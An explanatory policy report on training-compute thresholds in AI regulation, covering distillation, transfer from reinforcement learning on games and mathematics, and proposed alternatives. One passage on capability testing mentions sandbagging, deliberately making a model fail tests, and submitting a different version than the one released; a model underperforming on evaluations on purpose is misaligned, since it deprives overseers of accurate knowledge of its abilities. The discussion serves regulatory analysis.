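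The exemption for teachers has a larger effect on who is responsible for a student. Alibaba made the Qwen models and DeepSeek modified them, so the one-third criterion applies. For the smallest Qwen model, a third of the original training compute is about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used roughly a 750th of that, so under this criterion DeepSeek wouldn't be the provider of the student. If R1's training counted as part of the modification, DeepSeek's total would be about 60 times the limit.

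That criterion is only indicative, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the students outperformed the ordinary chat versions of the same models. A regulator could reasonably decide that the students' capabilities had changed enough to make DeepSeek the provider, but it would need test results to do so.

### Whether to count the teacher's training

The simplest reason for leaving out a teacher's training compute is that the same compute would be counted many times. R1 was trained once, but adding its 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to each of the six students would add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to their combined total. Every other model trained on R1's answers would add another 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

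This objection is weaker than it looks because a threshold applies to one model at a time, so the totals don't need to add up across the industry. The Commission already accepts repeated counting when developers reuse parameters. Qwen's pre-training counts towards every model that starts from Qwen's parameters, which is reasonable because each of them benefits from it.

A more serious difficulty is that a teacher model passes on only part of its capability, and nobody knows how to measure that part. Erben and colleagues argue that with full disclosure from every developer, a regulator would know the teacher's total compute but not how much of it had contributed to the quality of the data. Even if experiments showed how much a teacher had raised a student's scores, there would be no accepted way to convert that gain into operations.

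Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total avoids that problem but produces odd results. A student trained on ten of the teacher's answers would have the same 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP added to its total as one trained on a million. A model trained on graded answers from 17 other models would have the totals of all 17 added to its own. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students doesn't work either, because each new student would lower the totals of the earlier ones.

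It is also unclear how far back a count of the teachers' compute would have to go. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train R1's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. A complete count for the smallest student would therefore have to include R1's compute, some of OpenAI's, and probably some from many other models whose text is on the web.

Epoch AI argues that the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn, so a count that leaves it out will increasingly understate capability as distillation spreads. DistilBERT, an early distilled version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta later distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth. DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models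 supports Epoch's argument, because the one trained to copy R1 did far better than the one that learned by trial and error.

Erben and colleagues list distillation among the open questions, because a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities has more direct access to the teacher's knowledge than one trained on its finished text.

If the teachers' compute is not counted, the six students and phi-4 rank in the same order by training compute as by GPQA score. Training compute therefore still seems to indicate which of several distilled models is stronger, though seven models and one test are weak evidence. It is not a reliable way to compare distilled models with others, because phi-4 and three of the students beat GPT-4o on GPQA with between a sixth and a thirty-fifth of its training compute.

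Adding the teachers' compute would reduce that discrepancy, but the totals would match the distilled models' ranking by score less well. Phi-4 would have by far the largest total of the seven, at 3.9 × 10²⁵, but only the fourth-highest score. For a regulator who filters models by compute, leaving out the teacher's compute matters most when the teacher exceeds the threshold and the student is nearly as capable. The teacher's developer would have the strictest duties for the teacher, but a different company could release the student without any of them.

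European regulators have considered linking a student model to its teacher's safety work instead of its teacher's training compute. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a draft of the EU's code of practice included "safely derived models", which could come from distillation. Their developers could skip some safety work already done for the original model if the new one scored no higher on leading tests of general capability. Phi-4 would have failed that condition because it beat GPT-4o in science and mathematics. The industry paper proposed that the new model need only meet the condition in most categories of test, which phi-4 would probably have done.

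### Accusations of distillation

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that the base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, and added none from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training, though the web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models.

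The two accounts lead to different compute totals for the same text. An answer that DeepSeek found on a public web page adds only the compute used to train on it to the European count. If DeepSeek had obtained that answer privately from OpenAI's service, the forward passes that generated it would also count. An outsider can't tell which happened from the model or, in most cases, from the text.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed some 150,000 of these to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic could see the requests but not the training runs, so the figures don't show how many answers the companies trained on or how much their models gained from them.

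Such a campaign would need little computation. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 2,000 tokens and Claude used 200 billion parameters per token, generating them all would have taken about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the European threshold. Yet 16 million is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Counting the compute used to generate the answers would barely change a large model's total, even if the answers had improved the model considerably.

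Anthropic is also the only party that could calculate the figure properly, because it knows the size of its own model. Under the European rules, however, the student's developer provides the estimate. That developer would have to guess the size of the model it queried, and if it used fraudulent accounts to query it, it would have good reason not to mention the teacher.

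## Whether skills learned in games, mathematics or code carry over

Developers do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics, code and games. How much this training adds to general capability depends on transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task after training on another. Without transfer, the operations used in this training raise a model's compute total but not its general capability. A law that exempts narrow training may fail to cover a broadly capable model if the skills do transfer.

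AlphaGo Zero's skill couldn't carry over to other tasks, because its network accepts only Go positions. A language model that plays games in text can also take a mathematics test, so researchers can train it on one and test it on the other.

### Self-play on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and learned only from who won. Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each. The researchers then gave the models six mathematics tests, a science test and a test of broad knowledge, none of which resembled the games.

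| Starting model | Average before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The imitation column shows a control in which the model copied 25,000 games by the larger Qwen3-32B instead of playing its own. For the smallest model, copying produced more than half of the gain. Other controls kept self-play's rewards but changed the opponent. Training against random moves collapsed, and training against a fixed model helped at first and then levelled off. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average to 43.4, so one tiny game produced nearly all of the improvement.

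The training used very little computation. At 8 operations per parameter per token, and a generous 2,000 tokens per sample, the smallest model's run took:

- 8 × 4 billion × 51,200 × 2,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

If Alibaba pre-trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, self-play added less than a hundred-thousandth to its total.

Liu and colleagues think the games taught the model habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 classify the model's reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. Finding the same habits in both doesn't establish that the model learned them from the games.

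Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to format its answers. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won less often than a player choosing random moves, both at noughts and crosses (17.5 versus 24.5 per cent) and at Kuhn poker (21.5 versus 31.3 per cent). In Pig Dice, a game outside the training set, it won 0.2 per cent of the time, while every trained version and Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version won more than 97 per cent. The base model was probably failing to state legal moves in the required form. If it had similar trouble on the mathematics tests, any training that taught it to answer in the right form would have raised its scores.

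In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on the same three games, but first had them imitate Qwen3-32B's play. Imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5 to 60.6 on a set of 13 tests, and self-play then added 1.9 points. Self-play added 0.2 to 1.1 points for the other three models, though Mistral-Nemo still ended slightly below its original score. This isn't an exact replication, because it added an imitation stage and used different tests, but it fits the small gain that Liu and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1's student model, which had also learned to reason from a stronger model. Self-play on these games seems to help most when a model hasn't yet learned to reason at length.

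Li and colleagues also tested whether the answer format explains the gains from imitation. They removed the reasoning from their training games and kept only the moves in the required format. Qwen3-4B-Base's score then fell to 28.8, and the other models fell even further below their starting scores. Learning the format is therefore not enough to produce the gains. However, this training also taught the models to answer without reasoning first, so this control can't be used to measure how much the format contributes when the reasoning is left in.

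Whether the training data came from games or other problems made little difference. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 60.8 after imitating Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems, almost the same as after imitating the larger model's play in the three games. Much of what the smaller model learned was probably the larger model's way of reasoning. Increasing the variety of games from 4 families to 23, while holding the number of training games constant, raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

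*Stratagem* (2026) argues that in plain self-play, a model rewarded only for winning may learn rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside the game. It reports strong transfer to mathematics, general reasoning and code after changing how much weight each game receives in training.

### Problems that a model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced games with programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce the output, or the program itself from several examples. It earns a reward for each correct solution and another for setting a useful puzzle:

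- reward for the puzzle = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

For each puzzle it sets, the model earns a reward equal to the share of its attempts that fail, or nothing if they all fail. A puzzle that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. The model therefore learns to set puzzles that it can only just solve.

Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the title means there were no human-written training problems, though the model had been pre-trained in the ordinary way.

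After training entirely on code, Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 27.5 to 38.4, and that of its programming version, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Their programming averages rose less, by 3.2 and 5.0 points. Zhao and colleagues contrast the mathematics gains with an average gain of 0.65 points in six models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected programming problems.

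That comparison exaggerates the difference, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, far less than the 15.2 points the same model gained from training on puzzles it set itself. However, the version trained this way from plain Qwen2.5-7B finished only 1.4 points above the instruction-tuned model in mathematics, which Alibaba had produced from the same base model with ordinary post-training.

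Larger models gained more. The programming versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points over mathematics and code together. But the 14-billion-parameter model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter one, 20.2 against 23.9. It is unlikely to have been worse at mathematics, so its low starting score may again reflect trouble answering in the expected way.

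An outside test produced much less consistent results. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025) compared the three programming models with the models they were trained from, using mathematics problems and questions about law, finance, medicine and factual claims. The smallest gained 2.6 points on these tasks, the middle one lost 23.3 and the largest gained 24.3. The averages weight each test by its number of questions, so losses elsewhere could hide a gain in mathematics. Even so, such large differences between models trained by the same method make it risky to generalise from any one of them.

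### What mathematical training improves

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested whether the training method affects transfer by training three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions by Qwen3-32B either with or without its long reasoning.

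| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitating long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitating solutions without it | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |

Each figure is the average score on four tests. The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. The other reasoning tests cover science, programming, planning and medical questions. The tests in the last column include following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

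Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores in all three groups, while imitation sharply lowered them in the third. However, about two-thirds of reinforcement learning's gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Both imitation models scored slightly higher than that, including the one that had barely improved in mathematics, so the gain looks more like learning how to answer than like mathematical skill carrying over. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised the average score by about 9.5 points, and imitating long reasoning raised it by about 1.

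Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in an index, which has the same weakness:

- transfer index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics

The separate scores are more informative than the index. A relative gain is the change divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score dominates the average. The index for reinforcement learning is about 80, but it would be about 15 without the planning test. The highest index for other reasoning, 741.5, is for the model that imitated solutions without the long reasoning, because its gain in mathematics was so small.

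A plausible explanation for the damage from imitation is that it pushes a model towards another model's style on every token. When asked for a resignation email, the model that imitated long reasoning filled its response with "wait" and "alternatively". In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so it can improve without changing much of what it would otherwise write. Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 published models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept their other abilities better than those trained by imitation.

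If this result holds for much longer training, a model whose later training was mostly in one subject may still be general because its base model was. Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 might be examples. But the result may not extend that far, because Cursor's own training used several times the computation of the base model's pre-training, and Huan and colleagues' experiment was tiny by comparison.

### Which subjects gain from training in others

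In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) measured transfer among six subjects. They assembled Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (mostly predicting what a program will do) and table reading. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, and tested them on all six.

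Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on another subject, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on the same subject. Training on other subjects raised scores less on hard tests than on easy ones, even within mathematics and code. Training on an even mixture of all six subjects worked about as well as training on the tested subject alone, and sometimes better, though the mixture contained six times as many problems.

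A comparison with another developer's model illustrates these limits. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition but 0.5 per cent on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces who lives in which house. Guru-32B, trained on the whole Guru dataset, scored 34.9 per cent on AIME and 45.2 per cent on the puzzles. The puzzle score gives partial credit, so a result near zero may mean that Open-Reasoner-Zero failed to lay out its answers correctly, and the real difference in logical ability is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

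Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the pattern. The base models' pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so later training in almost any subject could bring out skills the models already had. The data included far fewer logic puzzles, so the models had to learn those skills from scratch. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the pre-training data. The subjects with small gains also included some of the hardest tests, so difficulty alone could account for part of the difference.

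Whether skills carry over also depends on which problems within a subject are used for training. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the harder mathematics problems, the AIME mathematics score was 5.9 points higher than with unfiltered training, but the score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, was 9.2 points lower.

Hu and colleagues examined whether training on mathematics and code carries over to law, finance and medicine. In 18 published models and their own experiments, they found that training on either mathematics or code improved performance in the other but did little for these subjects. The published models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, and lost 0.3 on the knowledge-heavy questions.

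In their own main experiment, the researchers trained the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 in other areas. The gap between mathematics and other areas widened as training continued, then levelled off. But a small Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other areas.

These results suggest that total training compute is a worse guide to ability in law or medicine when it includes a large amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Science seems to benefit more from such training. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, rose from 42.6 to 57.7 after training on mathematics alone. For a regulator worried about chemical or biological weapons, that gain is more relevant than the lack of progress in law.

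### Leaked tests, longer answers and small models

Contamination could make weak transfer look strong. If a base model was trained on the test questions, any further training that helps it produce orderly answers may raise its score, so training on poker could appear to improve its mathematics. Most of these experiments used Qwen models and public tests that are several years old. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, though the effect was much weaker in other model families. In the SPIRAL experiments, however, playing against random opponents didn't help, so an arbitrary reward wasn't enough there.

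The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test for Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024, before the competition took place. Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent and the programming version's from 3.3 to 10.0 per cent. Leaked questions can't explain these gains, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the first model went from one correct answer to four and the second from one to three.

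Longer answers may also explain some of the gains, but they can't explain all of them. In Cheng and colleagues' single-subject training, answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and tables, while rewards rose in all five.

These models are all small, at 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the evidence on size is mixed. Absolute Zero improved larger models more, including in mathematics. Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in the subject they had trained on than in others, and that this gap grew with model size. Both results are weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

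### Agents in simulated worlds

Developers also train models as agents, which take many actions in a simulated environment instead of answering a single question. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), by researchers at Meta, found that the realism of the training environment wasn't the main factor in how well this training carried over. Performance in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, improved more after training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, than after training in ALFWorld, a more realistic household simulation.

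The amount of information an agent has to process at each step and the amount of planning it needs to reach its goal predicted transfer better. Just adding information to an environment made the agents more robust in others. A regulator therefore can't judge how narrow a training environment is from its subject alone, since a box-pushing puzzle may prepare an agent for laboratory tasks better than a simulated kitchen does.

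### How much depends on a model trained on text

The self-play experiments began with models that could already read instructions, write programs and do some mathematics. Absolute Zero needs such a model to start, because the model learns from working programs that it writes itself.

The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B improved by only 3.2 points overall with Absolute Zero, against 10.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. Reinforcement learning directly on mathematics raised Llama's mathematics average from 3.4 to 7.2, only slightly above the 6.8 it reached with Absolute Zero, so poor transfer from code wasn't the main reason for its small gains.

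The SPIRAL results suggest the same. Octothinker, a Llama model with additional pre-training on mathematical text, gained 8.0 points from the three games, while the ordinary Llama model gained 2.0. The additional pre-training may not explain the whole difference, because the ordinary model had already received instruction tuning and Octothinker hadn't.

The most direct evidence comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who controlled what their models learned at each stage of training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reliably carried a skill into a new context only if pre-training had included some material from that context. This supports Cheng and colleagues' explanation. However, a small amount of material was enough, so later training may be able to build on even sparse coverage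 of a subject in pre-training.

How compute was divided between training stages also mattered. With the same total compute, adding an intermediate stage before reinforcement learning gave results 10.8 per cent better on hard, unfamiliar problems than reinforcement learning alone.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that Absolute Zero can only make solutions more likely if the base model already has some chance of producing them. In its tests, which followed those of Yue and colleagues, the base model again did better with many attempts per problem, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The claim still allows considerable transfer, because a model trained on trillions of tokens has some chance of producing a very wide range of solutions.

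Exempting a narrowly trained model is therefore safer if it started from random parameters, as AlphaGo Zero did, than if it started from a general language model.

None of these experiments shows general ability arising without pre-training on text, but they weren't designed to look for it, and their tests couldn't have detected it. A program that had learned only from games couldn't read a question about chemistry, so it would fail no matter how well it could plan or reason. Researchers would have to test it on unfamiliar games or simulated tasks that it could perceive and act in.

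## Proposed alternatives to counting operations

Training on mathematics or games sometimes improves a model's other abilities and sometimes doesn't, so a regulator can't judge how broadly capable a model is from the number of operations alone. Critics of compute thresholds raised similar doubts before reasoning models existed. They and others have proposed adjusting the count, testing models directly, basing thresholds on money, or regulating companies instead of models.

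### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time she led a research lab at Cohere, which develops language models.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. She attributes much of this to better data, fine-tuning, distillation and other techniques that need little or no extra training compute.

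These comparisons are of model size, which differs from training compute. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five times as much as Llama 3 8B, so in that case more compute produced a weaker model. But BLOOM, despite its size, trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half as much as Llama 3 8B. All these models are well below the legal thresholds, so comparing them can't show whether a threshold identifies the most advanced models.

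Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which amount of compute. Scaling laws mainly predict loss, often from fewer than 100 models, but lawmakers need to know about dangerous abilities several years ahead. She concedes that some skills are more predictable, such as code generation, which improves steadily over ten orders of magnitude of compute. But no legislation includes a scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number.

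Her third argument is that people use systems rather than models alone. A product may pass a question through several models, none of them above the threshold, or give a model a search engine and whole books to read. A compute count doesn't include these additions. It also doesn't distinguish models with safety training from those without, and it puts multilingual models at a disadvantage because they need more compute to perform equally well in each language.

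Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises this case for policymakers and warns that developers may work on staying below the threshold instead of reducing risk. It draws heavily on Hooker's essay, so it adds little independent support. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. The cost of chips is already a much stronger reason, so the extra incentive probably matters most to a developer just below the threshold.

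### The Joint Research Centre study's replies

Erben and colleagues accept several of these concerns and answer five of them in their study for the Joint Research Centre.

The European Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold, including a small model that beats larger ones. The threshold therefore doesn't have to be lowered every time smaller models improve, but this works only if somebody notices the capable model.

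They agree that lawmakers should explain their choice of number, and would set it to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That gives the threshold a clear purpose, but a mainly administrative one. The threshold depends on how many models a regulator can examine, and it doesn't show that models below it are safe.

One proposal for fixing vague measurement rules is to require both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate of training compute. Its proponents consider the hardware estimate reliable whatever the model's design, but it is less reliable for reinforcement learning than for pre-training because utilisation is harder to estimate.

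The study's reply about data quality and better training techniques is that regulators should consider both when they adjust the threshold. This fits poorly with its first reply, because more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but the study relies on designation to avoid lowering it and recommends raising it to 10²⁶.

Finally, they would have an expert body continuously review the threshold to keep it up to date. They leave out computation used after release, arguing that it is decided by the people who deploy the model and doesn't belong in a threshold for developers.

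### How long a first filter can last

Heim and Koessler think Hooker misjudges what compute thresholds are for. They think a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notification and testing, and a more accurate one can justify heavier duties. They compare this to ecological risk assessments in the United States, which first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and only then study the site in detail. They also think rules on discrimination, copyright or liability shouldn't depend on training compute.

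They would count only pre-training, but they suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. This margin looks about right for the first reasoning models, since o1 performed on graduate-level science questions like a model with about nine times as much pre-training as GPT-4o. Lowering the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would also have covered DeepSeek-R1, which used 3.4 × 10²⁴. However, reaching 10²⁴ costs only about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so a regulator would have to deal with many more models.

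Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from the time of GPT-4, defends the filter more simply, arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is probably an exception, because it outperformed GPT-4.5 at many tasks and was very likely trained with less compute.

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that compute thresholds are becoming a less effective filter. They still expect new capabilities to appear mostly in the models that use the most compute. Regulators could account for more efficient pre-training by updating the threshold from time to time, but developers now use compute in several different ways, and nobody knows how much capability each one adds or how they interact. The gain from reasoning training, for example, may depend on both the base model and the reward model.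 Tools also add capability without any training, as when Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to programming tools and databases. A compute count may therefore become worse even at identifying the most advanced models.

Proposals include research into better compute measures, more testing, and rules for organisations or for particular uses of AI. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become less informative if pre-training lost importance, but in 2024 they thought the change would be gradual.

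### Weighting operations by training method

One way to repair the count is to give more weight to operations that add more capability:

- weighted compute = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …

Each C is the compute used in one kind of training, and each w is its weight. Pre-training would have a weight of 1. The existing laws effectively give a weight of 1 to every operation they count and 0 to the rest.

The o1 estimates suggest what the weight for reinforcement learning might be. If GPT-4o took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, then reasoning training added at most 10²⁴, and o1 matched a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. The added operations were therefore equivalent to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, which means a weight of at least 80.

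This weight gives strange results for other models. All of R1's training after the base model took between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 5 to 20 per cent utilisation. Multiplying that by 80 brings R1's total to between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it might or might not reach the European threshold. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, would exceed the threshold because its self-play would count as 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor's programming model Composer 2.5 would have a total of about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although there is no evidence that it is as capable as a model pre-trained on that scale.

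The weight is too high for Composer because reinforcement learning brings smaller gains per operation as developers use more of it. The weight would also have to be much lower for creative writing than for mathematics. For distillation, it would have to be more than 4,000 to bring the total for R1's 32-billion-parameter student from 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, because fine-tuning the student took only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

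A regulator could let the weights vary with the amount and type of training, but it would need experiments that compare training methods at full scale. Developers rarely publish such experiments, and outsiders can't afford to run them. Heim and Koessler discuss a related measure, "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms. They consider it a better indicator of risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure.

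*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a cruder fix, which is to keep a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and add a lower one for some systems. The proposal is a response to models that become more capable by using more computation per answer. If a regulator applied the lower threshold to any model with reasoning training, it would only need to know which training methods the developer had used, and wouldn't need to calculate weights.

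### Thresholds that move with the largest models

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. According to the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. The number also grows faster each year, so a regulator that could examine every model at first would soon fall behind.

Erben and colleagues describe a threshold that would stay at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. They also consider raising the threshold in line with the growth of large training runs, which is about four- to fivefold a year. With fourfold growth, a threshold of 10²⁵ would rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years. If regulators reviewed the threshold only every six months, they would have to set it about twice as high as current models required, to allow for growth until the next review.

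Hooker would select the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. She compares this to the European Union's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and moves as incomes change. She argues that fixed limits work for things like birth weight because the distribution hardly changes from year to year.

The number of models that a percentage covers depends heavily on which models are ranked. If regulators ranked 200 major models, the top 5 to 10 per cent would be 10 to 20 models, the same number that Erben and colleagues propose. If they also ranked 100,000 small variants published online, the top 5 to 10 per cent would be about 5,000 to 10,000 models. Hooker suggests comparing general models with other general models and biological models with other biological models, which would help, but someone would still have to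 decide which variants to include.

Under a ranking, a developer also can't know before training whether its model will be in the top 20, because that depends on what its competitors do. A threshold tied to the largest known run is easier to plan around, but it gives the leading companies some control over the rule. If one of them announced a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶ and exempt many of its competitors' models and its own smaller ones. Erben and colleagues mention this risk of strategic announcements.

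More fundamentally, a moving threshold is still based on compute. If Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was the largest known run when R1 came out, the threshold would have been 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1 would have fallen about 10% short. A larger known run would have raised the threshold and left R1 further below it. R1 probably wouldn't have stayed on a list of the top 20 for long either, because Erben and colleagues expected at least 25 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2025.

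It is also unclear whether GPT-5 would fall above or below a moving threshold. The hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 implies a threshold between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the estimates for GPT-5 cover almost the same range.

Moving thresholds therefore do more to limit how many models are covered than to account for changes in training methods. Their defenders accept that older models drop out as the threshold rises, partly because society has had time to learn about those models and defend itself. That argument is weaker if a developer keeps adding new abilities to an old base model.

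### Combining capability tests into one score

Regulators could measure capability directly by testing models. A single test covers too little, so several proposals combine many tests into one score. Erben and colleagues describe a method that uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models:

- index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

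Each z is the number of standard deviations by which a model's score on one test is above or below the average. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a single number can capture much of the variation in scores. The Joint Research Centre published their work with a companion study on how to identify models with high-impact capabilities, the legal standard that the 10²⁵ threshold is a proxy for.

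The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together:

- expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 1 and the model's capability is 2 points above the test's difficulty, it should score 88 per cent. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. It also helps when models begin to get nearly everything right on older tests.

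The choice of tests can still change the ranking. On GPQA and MATH, which test science and mathematics, phi-4 averages 68 per cent and GPT-4o 63. Adding SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, lowers phi-4's average to 47 and GPT-4o's to 55. A regulator concerned with a particular danger may therefore learn more from a specialised test than from a general index. Hooker recommends such tests for this reason, for example in biology.

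Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a law that used only test results couldn't require a company to protect a model from theft during training. But a test after training is early enough for decisions about release, as it would have been for R1.

Developers can also deliberately make a model fail tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one they release. Even without such deception, a test may miss an ability if the questions are badly worded or the model has too little time to reason. Erben and colleagues suggest standard test procedures, a varied set of tests, and clear rules about which version to test and when. Heim and Koessler propose that evaluators fine-tune the model and use other techniques to bring out its full ability.

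Developers want high public scores to attract customers, so a regulator could also check its results against those the company announces. This wouldn't work for a model that the company used only internally, or for dangerous abilities that no company wants to advertise.

### Training cost

A cost threshold would measure what a developer spends on training a model. Erben and colleagues estimate that reaching the present European threshold costs about $7 million, and they see little advantage in stating the threshold in money. Computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after five years $7 million would buy about 4.5 times as much, or 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators would have to keep lowering a cost threshold to cover the same amount of computation.

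Deciding which costs to include is also hard. At $2 an hour, DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours for R1 and its base model come to less than $6 million, below the $7 million threshold. That figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which could easily put R1 over the threshold. Companies that own their chips don't pay rent for them, so a regulator would have to set a price for each chip-hour.

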